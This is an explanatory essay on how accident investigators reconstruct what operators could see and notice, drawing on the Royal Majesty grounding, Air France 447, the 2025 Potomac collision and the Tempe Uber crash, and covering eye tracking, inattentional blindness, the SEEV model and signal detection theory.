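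Much of this explanation comes from the NTSB itself, so the two accounts differ less over the facts than over the standard for judging the crew. The company's written instructions required a position check at least every 30 minutes, but did not say how to make it or mention comparing GPS with Loran-C. The NTSB relies instead on the long-standing rule of seamanship that nobody should navigate by a single source. The rule is reasonable, and a crew that followed it would very probably have found the error. But the NTSB gives no figures for how often officers on similar ships compared the two systems, so "overreliance" mostly restates the fact that these officers did not.

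The local-rationality account is weakest on the BB buoy. The second officer knew he had not seen it, but when the master asked, he said he had. Instructions posted on the bridge required him to call the master if a navigation mark failed to appear on time. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. This explains why he was not worried, but not why he gave the master a false answer. The criticism relies little on hindsight, because the answer was false when he gave it and left the master without a reason to investigate.

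The NTSB judged the radio calls from the second officer's point of view. It thought it reasonable that he did not respond, because the fishing boat gave a position about 17 miles from where he believed he was, and its calls did not sound urgent. It was less forgiving about the red lights. That distinction seems fair, because he could easily have assumed that the radio calls were for another ship, while the lookouts were describing what they could see from his own.

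## How can investigators establish what was visible?

Most of the display entries in the Royal Majesty timeline are estimates, because nothing on the bridge recorded the screens. Airliners' flight data recorders store far more than the ship's bell log did, but they don't record the screens either. They store values that pass between the aircraft's systems, such as an airspeed or the state of a warning. Display software turns those values into the picture the pilots see, and it may smooth a value, delay it, hide it or show a different one.

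Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Its data recorder stored about 1,300 parameters. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency (BEA), gives several examples of how recorded values could differ from what the displays showed. The pilots' main displays showed the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) only above 0.5. The standby instrument showed 30 knots for any speed from 0 to 30. The central message screen had seven lines, and the crew had to clear the first messages to read any that did not fit.

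A data recorder can also miss something the crew heard. The stall warning sounded twice in the first ten seconds of the emergency, for 0.9 and 0.4 seconds. Both were too short to show up in the data recorder's stall-warning parameter, but investigators identified them on the cockpit voice recording.

### Cameras, screen captures, re-runs and sightlines

The most direct way to establish what was visible is to film the instrument panel. The video records the displays as they looked, along with switch positions and the pilots' hands. But it can miss small print or a brief flicker, and a ceiling camera's view may differ from the pilot's because, for instance, sunlight glares off a screen differently at each angle. The video also doesn't establish what anyone looked at.

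In 2000, the NTSB asked the FAA to require crash-protected image recorders in airliner cockpits, with at least two hours of colour images showing every control position and every action by people in the cockpit. It renewed the request in 2015, but by 2025 the FAA had still not required them. After Flight 447, the BEA also called for image recorders that cover the whole instrument panel, and for very strict rules to keep the recordings confidential.

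Pilots' unions object to cockpit cameras because recordings of people at work, and sometimes of their deaths, could leak or be used to discipline them. They also argue that the existing recorders are good enough. American law forbids the NTSB to publish cockpit voice or video recordings and limits their use in court, and a camera can film the panel without filming faces. This is a reasonable answer to the privacy objection in the United States, but aircraft also crash in countries with weaker protections. The unions' second argument is harder to defend, because investigators of the Flight 447 crash needed elaborate calculations to recover part of what a camera would have shown.

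Ships now carry voyage data recorders, which save the radar picture about every 15 seconds. A recorder on the Royal Majesty would have preserved the radar range and the target that the chief officer took for the BA buoy. It would probably not have preserved the small letters on the GPS receiver, because it captures only the screens connected to it. A signal that lasts five seconds has only a one-in-three chance of appearing in a saved picture. Because the recorder copies the image before it reaches the monitor, a screen dimmed until it is unreadable can look clear in the recording.

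Without pictures of the display, investigators can re-create it by feeding the recorded data into the display software or a simulation of it. The result is only as reliable as their knowledge of the inputs, including anything the crew typed or selected. The BEA used this method to recalculate the maximum altitude that Flight 447's computer recommended to the pilots, but had to assume that they had left one setting at its default value. The recalculated figure rose briefly to 37,500 feet at about 01:50, and at 01:52 the voice recorder captured one of the pilots remarking that it had moved to "three seventy-five". A match like this is good evidence that the re-creation was right, at least for that number.

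To reconstruct the view through a window, investigators work out where each object was and what stood in the way. They did this after two sightseeing planes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, using recorded positions, laser scans of similar cockpits and passengers' photographs. Cox reports in *Alaska Air Tour Accident Analysis Points to Needed Changes* that one pilot had no chance of spotting the other plane, which was above and behind him, because his cockpit structure, right wing and right-seat passenger hid it.

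A sightline study is strongest when it shows that an operator could not have seen something. A clear line of sight proves much less, since a laser scan of a cockpit doesn't show how well the pilot could see. When two small planes collided near Soldotna, Alaska, in 2020, killing seven people, simulations showed that both pilots had enough time to evade. But one of them had severely impaired vision, according to Plane & Pilot's *Soldotna, Alaska, Fatal Midair*, and the aviation authorities had earlier refused him a medical certificate.

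### Air France 447: the display nobody recorded

At 02:10:05, the autopilot on Flight 447 switched itself off, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain was resting, so the co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls, and he pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, then stalled because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. It hit the sea at 02:14:28. To explain why the co-pilot kept pulling back, investigators needed to know what his instruments showed.

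The data recorder stored the speeds shown on the left-hand display and the standby instrument. It recorded the right-hand speed only when the left-hand one was invalid, and did not mark the change. The BEA therefore had to infer most of what the pilot flying saw. It combined the recorder data with maintenance messages that the aircraft transmitted and with fault messages from the memory of two guidance computers recovered from the seabed.

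The right-hand probe began to ice up between 02:10:03.5 and 02:10:05. It cleared at least briefly after that, and was clear for good by 02:10:46 at the latest. The BEA reconstructed the longest and shortest possible blockages but could not tell which was more likely. The speed shown to the pilot flying is therefore only partly known for about 40 seconds, including most of the climb. The other co-pilot then changed the source of the right-hand speed, apparently to give the pilot flying a valid reading. The original source was about to recover, so the switch kept a wrong speed on his display for longer.

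The re-creation also suggested a plausible reason why the pilot flying said, "I have the impression we have speed", and reduced the engines to idle 51 seconds after the main stall warning began at 02:10:51. Each main display had an arrow that showed the predicted speed ten seconds ahead. When the blocked probe cleared, the measured speed jumped, and the software treated the jump as acceleration. Around the time the warning began, the arrow could therefore have pointed to a considerable gain in speed, although the aircraft was losing speed. The BEA lists the arrow among several clues that may have made the pilot fear flying too fast.

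#### The flight director

The flight director is a pair of green bars in the middle of the main display that show the pilot how to steer to reach a selected target. When the speeds disagreed, the bars disappeared. The autopilot and the automatic thrust control stayed off until someone switched them back on, but the bars came back by themselves whenever the computers had usable data again.

The recorder stored whether the flight director bars were showing, but not their position. Even the record of whether they were showing was misleading at 02:10:05, when it registered the loss of the right-hand flight director. The right-hand display had switched to commands from the left-hand computer and was still showing bars. The bars first disappeared at 02:10:08 and, by the BEA's reconstruction, came back six times before the crash. When they returned at 02:10:26, their target was a climb of 6,000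 feet per minute. From 02:10:47 they were visible for 53 seconds with a target climb of 1,400 feet per minute, so they were guiding the pilot to climb when the main stall warning began at 02:10:51.

The BEA recalculated the position of the bars as a range. The range was narrow for some of the time, but for about 14 seconds only its upper limit was known. After the stall warning began, the nose stayed close to the commanded position and on average slightly above it. The BEA concludes that the pilot was probably trying to follow the bars. That seems a fair reading, but he never mentioned the bars, and he could have held the nose at a similar angle for another reason. The BEA itself suggests that he may have remembered the nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees from the stall procedure for take-off.

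#### Why the stall warning stopped

The A330's stall warning sounds when the highest valid reading of the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) passes a threshold that depends on the Mach number. Going by the recorded angles, the early warnings should have continued until about 02:10:15.5 and sounded again from 02:10:17 to 02:10:19. The BEA thinks ice had probably made all three measured Mach numbers far too low. This would have raised the threshold to about 10 degrees and silenced the warning, causing the first gap.

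The later gaps had a different cause. If all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, the software rejects the angle-of-attack readings, and the warning cannot sound. The designers reasoned that the sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle properly, and that bad readings would cause false alarms. But Flight 447 was falling with its wings at about 40 degrees to the airflow, which made the measured speeds drop sharply. Lowering the nose could therefore make the readings valid again and start the warning, while raising it could stop the warning. The warning restarted ten times after 02:11:45, and the BEA found that the pilot apparently responded at least twice by pulling the nose up.

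The captain, who returned to the cockpit at 02:11:42, heard the stall alarm start and stop, although the angle of attack stayed far beyond the stall threshold until the end. An investigator who had only the angle of attack might assume that the alarm sounded all the way down. The BEA thinks that the intermittent alarm confused the captain's analysis, but that by then it was doubtless too late to recover.

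Nobody knows whether the crew cleared any messages from the central screen, so the BEA's pictures of it assume that they did not. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main stall warning began, and the BEA could not rule out that the co-pilots failed to identify the new sound. The re-creation can establish that the warning was available, but not whether they took it in.

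### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet, PSA Airlines Flight 5342, collided over the Potomac River near Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Controllers there often relied on visual separation. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Bramble, 2026) describes this as a pilot seeing the other aircraft and, on a controller's instruction, keeping clear of it. What the crews could see was therefore central to the investigation.

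#### What the altimeters showed

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) puts the collision at 278 feet above sea level, above the helicopter route's published maximum of 200 feet. The pilots' barometric altimeters, which measure altitude from air pressure, probably showed a lower figure, so the collision altitude alone doesn't show that the crew ignored the limit.

The data recorder did not directly show what the altimeters displayed. Its "barometric altitude" parameter was mislabelled, because the value was not corrected for local air pressure. The value also came from a separate sensor unit, while the altimeters made their own conversion from pressure to altitude. To see what the altimeters would show, the NTSB used data from a regular mission in which the pilots of three Black Hawks wore chest cameras. All three altimeters read below the true altitude.

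The Army then added up the permitted errors for a helicopter with the same external equipment as the one that crashed. The total was 106 to 131 feet, made up of 20 to 45 feet for the instrument, 50 feet for the disturbed air around the helicopter, and 36 feet for the temperature on the test day. The test day was warm, so the temperature figure can't be applied directly to a January night. Without it, the total is 70 to 95 feet. The pilots' union, ALPA, concludes in *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) that the crew probably saw an altitude about 100 feet too low and believed they were under the limit.

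That would put the reading at roughly 180 feet. However, the panel also had a radio altimeter, which measures height above the surface and would have been close to correct over the river. Both readings were available, so the low one makes the crew's mistake understandable but doesn't prove that they couldn't have noticed it.

#### What each crew could see

To reconstruct the view outside, the NTSB worked out the position and angle of both aircraft from radar, position broadcasts and flight recorders. It used laser scans of similar cockpits to find out what the window frames and the other people would have blocked, then recreated the views in Microsoft Flight Simulator 2024. In the helicopter, the instructor sat on the right and the pilot on the left. The study modelled night vision goggles, which have a 40-degree field of view. The table puts the controller's first call 1 minute 57 seconds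 before the collision, based on the NTSB's clock times (20:46:02 and about 20:47:59), although the NTSB gives the gap as 2 minutes 57 seconds.

| Time before collision | From the jet | From the helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min 57 s | Helicopter low in the windshield, less than 1 degree across | Controller first mentions the jet. It is 6.5 nautical miles away, 80 degrees to the instructor's right, one light among several. The instructor and the cockpit structure hide it from the pilot |
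| 1 min 16 s | Still small, against city lights | Jet now unobstructed in the pilot's left windshield |
| 33 s | As above | Jet leaves the instructor's goggles on the left if he looks straight ahead |
| 19 s | Cockpit alert: "Traffic, traffic", with no direction | Controller asks whether the crew has the jet in sight. The instructor would have to turn his head left |
| 15 s | As above | Jet just above the city lights, near the horizon and over a bright hotel |
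| 10 s | Helicopter emerges against the dark river | Jet still in the pilot's left windshield |
| About 1 s | Helicopter obvious | Jet suddenly large |

The NTSB writes that the jet was in the instructor's field of view for almost the whole three minutes, but this describes only the geometry and would be a poor basis for saying that he had three minutes to see it. When the controller first mentioned the jet, with less than two minutes left, the instructor would have had to look far to his right and pick the correct light from several. If the helicopter stood out to the jet's pilots for only about ten seconds, they had less than the 12.5 seconds that the FAA allows for recognising a converging aircraft and getting out of its way.

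The laser scans support the claim that the instructor blocked the pilot's view at the time of the first call. The claim that the helicopter was hard to see until the last ten seconds is less secure, because it depends on simulated lighting that the NTSB admits was inaccurate. The simulator made two landmarks much too bright, which casts doubt on the rest of the city lights, and it dimmed or left out some of the jet's own lights. Both errors would make an aircraft harder to find in the simulation than it really was. But the simulation also left out some of the other aircraft in the sky that night, which would make the right one easier to pick out. The goggle images were only approximate.

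Investigators flew a similar helicopter and jet past the airport on two moonless nights in March 2025, then checked the simulated scenes against video and photographs from the flights. The footage confirmed the extent of the city lights. It is less useful for deciding exactly when a dim light became noticeable, because a phone or action camera doesn't respond to darkness the way an eye does.

The NTSB also scanned the control tower and plotted both aircraft against its windows, pillars and overhead screens, as seen from the controller's position. The plot uses a single fixed viewpoint, but he could move around, and investigators did not know exactly where he was. A pillar across the flight path in the plot may therefore not have blocked his view of the aircraft.

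#### The tablets

The helicopter crew had tablets with an app that displayed nearby traffic. The NTSB ran the recorded positions through a simulation of the app and found that the app could have produced an alert 48 seconds before the collision, giving the jet's direction, distance and relative height. That alert would have been earlier and more specific than the "Traffic, traffic" that the jet's crew received.

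The alert probably did not reach anyone. The crew's helmets could not receive sound from the tablets. Other pilots in the battalion usually strapped their tablets to their thighs and had to tilt their heads down to see them. Army pilots told investigators that they did not monitor the tablets on these routes because low-level flying was too demanding. The NTSB could not determine whether either accident pilot had a tablet strapped on.

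## What does eye tracking prove about what an operator saw?

An accurate reconstruction of a display doesn't show whether the operator looked at it. If a camera recorded her eyes, investigators can often work out the direction of her gaze to within a few degrees and its timing to within a fraction of a second, but inferring from this what she noticed is much harder.

### How an eye tracker works

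Most eye trackers shine infrared light at the face and film the eyes. The light makes a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to this reflection, and software calculates the direction of gaze from the offset between the two. To calibrate the tracker, the person looks at several points at known positions. The estimate gets worse if the person moves after calibration or wears glasses that reflect the light.

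Engineers state a tracker's error as an angle, so the error on the display grows with distance and is roughly the viewing distance multiplied by the tangent of the angle. A good laboratory tracker may be wrong by half a degree to one degree, which is a quarter to half an inch on a screen 28 inches away. Trackers in cars can be much less accurate. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives a maximum error of 4.1 degrees for the driver-facing camera in a Ford Mustang Mach-E, or 2.6 inches at a distance of 36 inches. With the same error, a tracker two feet from the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver could have been off by 1.7 inches, which is probably too much to show whether an officer was reading the coordinates or the letters SOL and DR on the same small screen.

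People's eyes jump several times a second, and between jumps the gaze rests briefly on one place. Each rest is called a fixation. Software typically counts a fixation when the gaze stays within a small area for at least about a tenth of a second. Analysts draw a boundary around each part of the display and assign each fixation to the area it falls in. A tight boundary misses some looks at an instrument, while a loose one includes looks at its neighbours. If a finding depends on whether someone looked at one small indicator, investigators should check that it still holds with a different boundary.

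The recording rate also limits how precisely a glance can be timed. The Ford stored the driver's gaze five times a second, so a glance that appears in only one sample could have lasted anywhere from an instant to almost 0.4 seconds.

### Facing, looking, recognising, understanding

"She saw the warning" can mean that the operator faced the display, looked at the warning, recognised it, or understood what it meant. Head position is evidence that she faced the display. A gaze record can also show, within the tracker's error, that she looked at the warning. To show that she recognised or understood it, investigators need something she did or said.

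An eye-tracking record can be wrong about what a driver was looking at. In March 2024, a Mach-E in Philadelphia drove into two stationary cars and killed both their drivers. It was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. A picture from the driver-facing camera showed part of an object that was probably a phone. NTSB investigators put another driver in a similar posture in the same model of car and asked him to look at a phone held in front of him. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" whether the phone was upright or sideways, so someone relying on that record would have concluded that he was watching the road.

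Eight days before the Philadelphia crash, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary car in San Antonio and killed the stationary car's driver. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked mostly at the centre screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, and glanced very briefly at the windshield three times in between. His last glance was towards the windshield, and he neither braked nor steered. The system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. He told the police at the scene, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all", but later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

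### Missing what the eyes land on

Much of the evidence that people can look at something and miss it comes from radiology. In *Visual Scanning, Pattern Recognition and Decision-making in Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (1978), Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded readers' eye positions as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. They then sorted the missed nodules by how the readers had looked at them:

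- **Search errors (30%).** The gaze never came near the nodule.
- **Recognition errors (25%).** The gaze reached the nodule but stayed only briefly.
- **Decision errors (45%).** The gaze stayed long enough that the reader had probably registered the spot and then dismissed it.

In 70% of the misses, the reader had looked at or near the nodule. The division between recognition and decision errors is less certain, because researchers infer what happened in the reader's mind from how long the reader looked. They now commonly use a cutoff of about one second.

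Some evidence suggests that long looks can mark abnormalities the viewer fails to report. Kundel and colleagues later circled every place where trainee radiologists had looked for more than a second in total, and let them examine the X-ray again. Their performance improved by 16%, while a second look without circles made no difference. But this may depend on expertise. A comparison described in the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging found that radiologists look longer at nodules they fail to report than at healthy tissue, but medical students do not.

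The 1978 proportions do not hold even for other kinds of scan. Rubin and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched three-dimensional CT scans containing 157 nodules. According to Diagnostic Imaging, one radiologist's gaze passed near 100 of the nodules, and the radiologist reported 47 of those. The other 57 nodules were search errors and 53 were errors of recognition or decision, so search accounted for about half of the misses, compared with 30% in the 1978 data. An investigator therefore can't apply percentages from a radiology study to a cockpit.

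The same experiment suggests that investigators can learn more from the absence of a look than from a recorded one. Of 992 correct detections, 990 were within 50 pixels of a point where the radiologist had looked. This is partly because people who notice something out of the corner of an eye usually turn to look at it. It also depends on the target, since a faint nodule needs a direct look and a flashing red light may not.

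In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

In *The Invisible Breast Cancer* (2021), Williams and colleagues used a medical abnormality instead of a gorilla, which radiologists have no need to find. Of 50 radiologists searching a scan for lung nodules, 66% missed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across. When another 30 searched for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. The miss rate depended on the task, and neither experience nor search behaviour predicted who would miss the mass. This is a reason for accident investigators to find out what the operator was looking for, as well as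 where they were looking.

In *Sensitivity to Visual Features in Inattentional Blindness* (2025), Nartker and colleagues asked people who denied noticing an unexpected object to guess its colour, shape or position. They guessed better than chance. Participants in general also leaned towards denying that they had noticed the object. So an operator who says "I never saw it" may be sincere and still have taken in some information about the object, though she may not have been able to use it.

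An operator can look at a display without understanding what it means. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than at the labels showing which mode the automation was in, and they often failed to notice when the mode changed by itself. Sometimes they looked at the label but did not work out what the mode would make the aircraft do. The researchers could tell because they also recorded what the pilots did and tested their knowledge of the automation.

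### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The official report is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

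Uber had installed a unit with one camera facing the road and another facing the operator. The road camera filmed the collision, which investigators could match to the vehicle's log. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that they built the log's timeline from a playback of sensor data supplied by Uber and checked data such as speed against Volvo's recorders. The camera facing the operator was not an eye tracker, so the times of her glances are approximate.

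| Time before impact | Operator | Vehicle's log | What a forward gaze would have allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Looks down | About 44 mph | Pedestrian not yet detected by the car |
| 5.6 s | Looking down | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Clear line of sight at 350 feet, but the car is still in a curve |
| 3.9 s | Looking down | Predicts that the "vehicle" will stay in the next lane | The road straightens. The pedestrian is where drivers normally look |
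| 1.2 s | Looking down | Recognises an emergency, then holds off braking for one second | Roughly the last moment at which full braking could stop the car in time |
| About 1 s | Looks up | No alert yet | Full braking could only reduce the speed of impact |
| 0.2 s | Looking at the road | Sounds an alert | Too late |
| 0.02 s | Starts to steer left | 39 mph | Too late |

The entry for 1.2 seconds differs from the NTSB's figures. Investigators calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. They seem to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds it takes to stop from the time left before impact. But a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed, so this sets the deadline too early. From 44 mph, the car needed about 70 feet to stop. It left the curve 243 feet from the point of impact, so it could have travelled 173 feet, or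 about 2.7 seconds, before braking. An attentive driver therefore had somewhat more time than the NTSB calculated, assuming the brakes took full effect at once.

Whether such a driver would have noticed the pedestrian is a separate question. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague wearing dark clothes like the pedestrian's, and could see her from 637 feet away. He was driving at 5 mph and knew his colleague was there, so the test shows that the pedestrian was visible but gives little evidence of how quickly an unsuspecting driver would have noticed her. In the road camera's video, the pedestrian appears only two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found it much easier to see than the video suggests.

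The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Local radio station KJZZ reported in *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018) that Tempe police went further, concluding that the crash would not have happened if the operator had been watching the road. "Likely" is the better word, because nobody measured how many drivers would have noticed the pedestrian in time.

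#### What was she looking at?

The video shows that the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. It does not show what she was looking at, because the console was out of the camera's view.

Investigators relied on other records for that. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told them she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no touches and shown nothing that needed a response. This rules out the use she described, though she could still have been looking at the tablet's screen. Her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to the show and was reading work messages on a company phone, according to the Associated Press. Her gaze is consistent with either watching the show or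 reading messages, and in both cases she wasn't watching the road.

Complacency is a meaningful charge here because Uber's procedures required the operator to monitor the road, the video shows how often she did, and a look at the road in the last few seconds would probably have revealed the pedestrian. But the gaze record does not show why her habit of looking away lasted. The NTSB also blamed Uber, which had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months before the crash and rarely checked the videos of the remaining operators.

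### When nobody recorded the eyes

Head position is the nearest substitute for gaze, but people can move their eyes far without turning their heads. A single picture taken two seconds before the San Antonio crash shows the driver sitting upright and facing forward, with his head turned slightly to the right. Without the gaze data, an investigator might have wrongly concluded that he was watching the road.

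Software can now extract more from old footage. The FHWA, the American highway agency, has published open-source neural networks for analysing drivers' behaviour in recorded video. The networks' estimates still depend on a usable view of the eyes.

Control inputs can show that an operator responded to something. The Tempe operator's late steering suggests that she recognised the danger within about a second of looking up. On Flight 447, the co-pilot's inputs suggest that he was looking at the flight director bars. A lack of input is much harder to interpret, because a driver who doesn't brake may not have looked, may not have recognised the hazard, or may have run out of time.

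With no record of the individual at all, investigators can estimate where people in that position usually look. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed the SEEV model for this. It scores each place a person might look on four things: *salience*, how strongly it attracts the eye; *effort*, how far the eyes or head must move to reach it; *expectancy*, how often something changes there; and *value*, how much the information matters to the task. One common version is:

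attention = s × salience − f × effort + x × expectancy + v × value

The letters s, f, x and v are weights that the analyst chooses or fits to data. For the chemical plant operator, this example sets every weight to 1 and uses invented scores from 0 to 3. Screen one, with the tank alarm, gets 3 for salience, 0 for effort, 3 for expectancy and 3 for value. The model subtracts effort and adds the rest, so the total is 9. Screen three, with the small amber light, gets 1, 2, 1 and 2, for a total of 2. If she looked only at these two screens, the model would give screen three 2/11 of her attention, or about 18%.

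Such predictions can be accurate on average. In *Modeling Drivers' Visual Attention Allocation While Interacting With In-Vehicle Technologies* (2006), Horrey, Wickens and Consalus reported that the model explained about 95% of the variance in how drivers in a simulator divided their gaze. That figure describes shares of looking over many glances, so it doesn't show that the model can predict a single glance at a particular moment.

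The model makes the same prediction for two operators who each spend 18% of their time on screen three, even if they time their looks differently. If the valve light is amber for 20 seconds, an operator who looks for two seconds every 11 seconds is certain to look at the screen while it is amber, but one who looks for a full minute every five and a half minutes has only a 24% chance of doing so.

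## How likely must noticing be before a failure counts as detectable?

To test whether a failure was detectable, investigators need to set a minimum probability of noticing it and a deadline. For the stuck valve at the chemical plant, they might ask whether at least 80% of trained operators, while handling the same tank alarm, would have recognised the fault within ten minutes. "She should have noticed" specifies neither, so it is hard to say what evidence would refute it.

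How likely an operator is to notice a signal in time can depend a lot on the deadline and the signal. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, showed 86 students videos of six dials with moving pointers and asked them to press a key whenever a pointer crossed a line. The students pressed the key within half a second of about half the crossings. For about 80% of the crossings, the nearest key press came within 0.7 seconds, although some of those presses were probably meant for a different dial. Results for individual dials ranged from 16% to 66%, even with the same students doing the same task.

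### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

An operator who sees the amber light still has to decide whether it means trouble. Signal detection theory describes yes-or-no decisions like this one, based on ambiguous evidence. If the valve is stuck, intervening is a hit and doing nothing is a miss. If the valve is working properly, intervening is a false alarm.

Her results depend partly on her sensitivity, written d′, which is how well she can tell a stuck valve from a healthy one. In the basic version of the theory, the evidence from each kind of valve varies along a bell curve. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines d′ as the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Her results also depend on her criterion, which is how much evidence she requires before she intervenes. Investigators can estimate both from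 her rates of hits and false alarms:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. A negative c means she intervenes on weak evidence. The table shows three operators, each with a d′ of 2, in a plant where one check in 1,000 involves a real failure.

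| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Result of 10,000 checks, 10 of them real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (c = −1) | 98% | 50% | About 10 failures caught, 5,000 false alarms |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 84% | 16% | About 8 caught, 1,600 false alarms |
| Strict (c = 1) | 50% | 2% | About 5 caught, 230 false alarms |

The cautious operator catches twice as many failures as the strict one, but she raises about 500 false alarms for each failure she catches. If every false alarm shuts down a reactor, no plant's managers will tolerate that for long. Failures are so rare, with 999 healthy checks for each one, that even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than catches.

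*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to calculate the best criterion from the probability of a signal, the sensitivity, and the harm or benefit of each outcome. Suppose a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, and nothing else does any harm. An operator with a d′ of 2 then keeps the total harm lowest by requiring so much evidence that she misses 56% of the failures. An investigator who sees only one of those misses may call her careless, even though her criterion was the best available.

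Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, raise a similar problem about the bank UBS, which in 2011 reported losses of over $2 billion from unauthorised trading. The bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether the resignation was justified, since anti-fraud systems produce so many false positives. The answer depends partly on how many similar warnings the bank had received and how many had been wrong.

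A low hit rate can therefore have two causes. If the operator couldn't tell a stuck valve from a healthy one, the plant needs a better display. If she could, but had learned to wait for strong evidence, her managers should look at how they treat people who raise false alarms. Accuracy scores can hide this difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that review recommendations, points out that a reviewer's accuracy can change because it detects flaws better or because it has become more ready to report one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies signal detection to people who monitor AI systems, and adds that the relevant cues must be accessible, observable and timely.

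### A formula for noticing

An operator with several screens also has to look at the right one while the signal is there. In a simple model, she looks at the display r times a minute, the signal lasts D minutes, and each look has probability p of leading to recognition. The model assumes that she looks at random moments and that each look is independent of the others.

Looks that lead to recognition then occur at random at a rate of r × p. To find the chance that none occurs during the signal, divide D into n slices, each too short for more than one look. The chance of a successful look in any one slice is rpD/n, so the chance of none in all n slices is (1 − rpD/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rpD), which gives:

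chance of noticing = 1 − exp(−rpD)

With one look a minute and p = 0.5, an operator has about a 15% chance of noticing a 20-second signal and about a 99% chance of noticing a 10-minute one. D includes only the time before the deadline, even if the signal continues after it. If the light stays amber for forty minutes but the reactor can't be saved after ten, and she needs two minutes to respond, D is eight minutes.

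The 99% is probably much too high, because an operator who has dismissed the light once is likely to dismiss it again for the same reason. Suppose that half of the operators know what amber means and recognise the problem at every look, while the other half think it means nothing and never recognise the problem. The average p is still 0.5, and the chance of noticing the 20-second signal falls only from 15% to 14%. But the chance of noticing the 10-minute signal falls from 99% to 50%, because looking ten times doesn't help the operators who think amber means nothing. If we instead make the milder assumption that each failed look halves the chance that the next one will succeed, the 10-minute figure is 71%, and leaving the light on for longer hardly raises it.

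The Royal Majesty may be a real example. Going by their schedule, the officers read the GPS screen 33 times without noticing the letters SOL and DR. If each reading had an independent 10% chance of catching the letters, the officers would have missed them every time in only about 3% of such voyages. The chance may have been far below 10%, or the misses may have been connected, since the same few officers did the readings and were used to seeing those letters. It could also have been bad luck. Ships whose officers notice a lost signal don't run aground because of it, so accident investigators mostly see the unlucky voyages.

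What an instrument is doing also affects when people look at it. In the experiment by Eisma and colleagues, the students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the line as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at fast-moving pointers. A formula based on someone's average rate of looking will therefore underestimate the chance of noticing a pointer that swings towards its limit. This effect is much weaker for a small light that changes colour and then stays still.

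Because of these problems, the formula is most useful for checking whether a confident claim is plausible. With p still at 0.5, an operator would have to look at screen three about 14 times a minute to have a 90% chance of noticing the 20-second signal. Anyone who says she would almost certainly have seen the light has to explain how she could look that often while handling a tank alarm.

### Did the operator look often enough?

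SEEV and similar models predict where people look. To work out how often they need to look, the psychologist John Senders borrowed a theorem from communications engineering in the 1950s and 1960s. To reconstruct a varying signal, one has to sample it at least twice per cycle of its fastest component. If the fastest component of a pointer's movement has 0.48 cycles a second, an observer needs to look at the pointer at least 0.96 times a second.

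In one of Senders's experiments, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and looked at each dial at close to the theoretical rate. With six dials, a different group looked at the fastest one about half as often as the theory required and at the slowest more than three times as often. Eisma and colleagues found almost the same pattern in their students. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) advised analysts to allow for the limits of these simple theories and proposed that what an observer sees in one look affects how soon he looks again.

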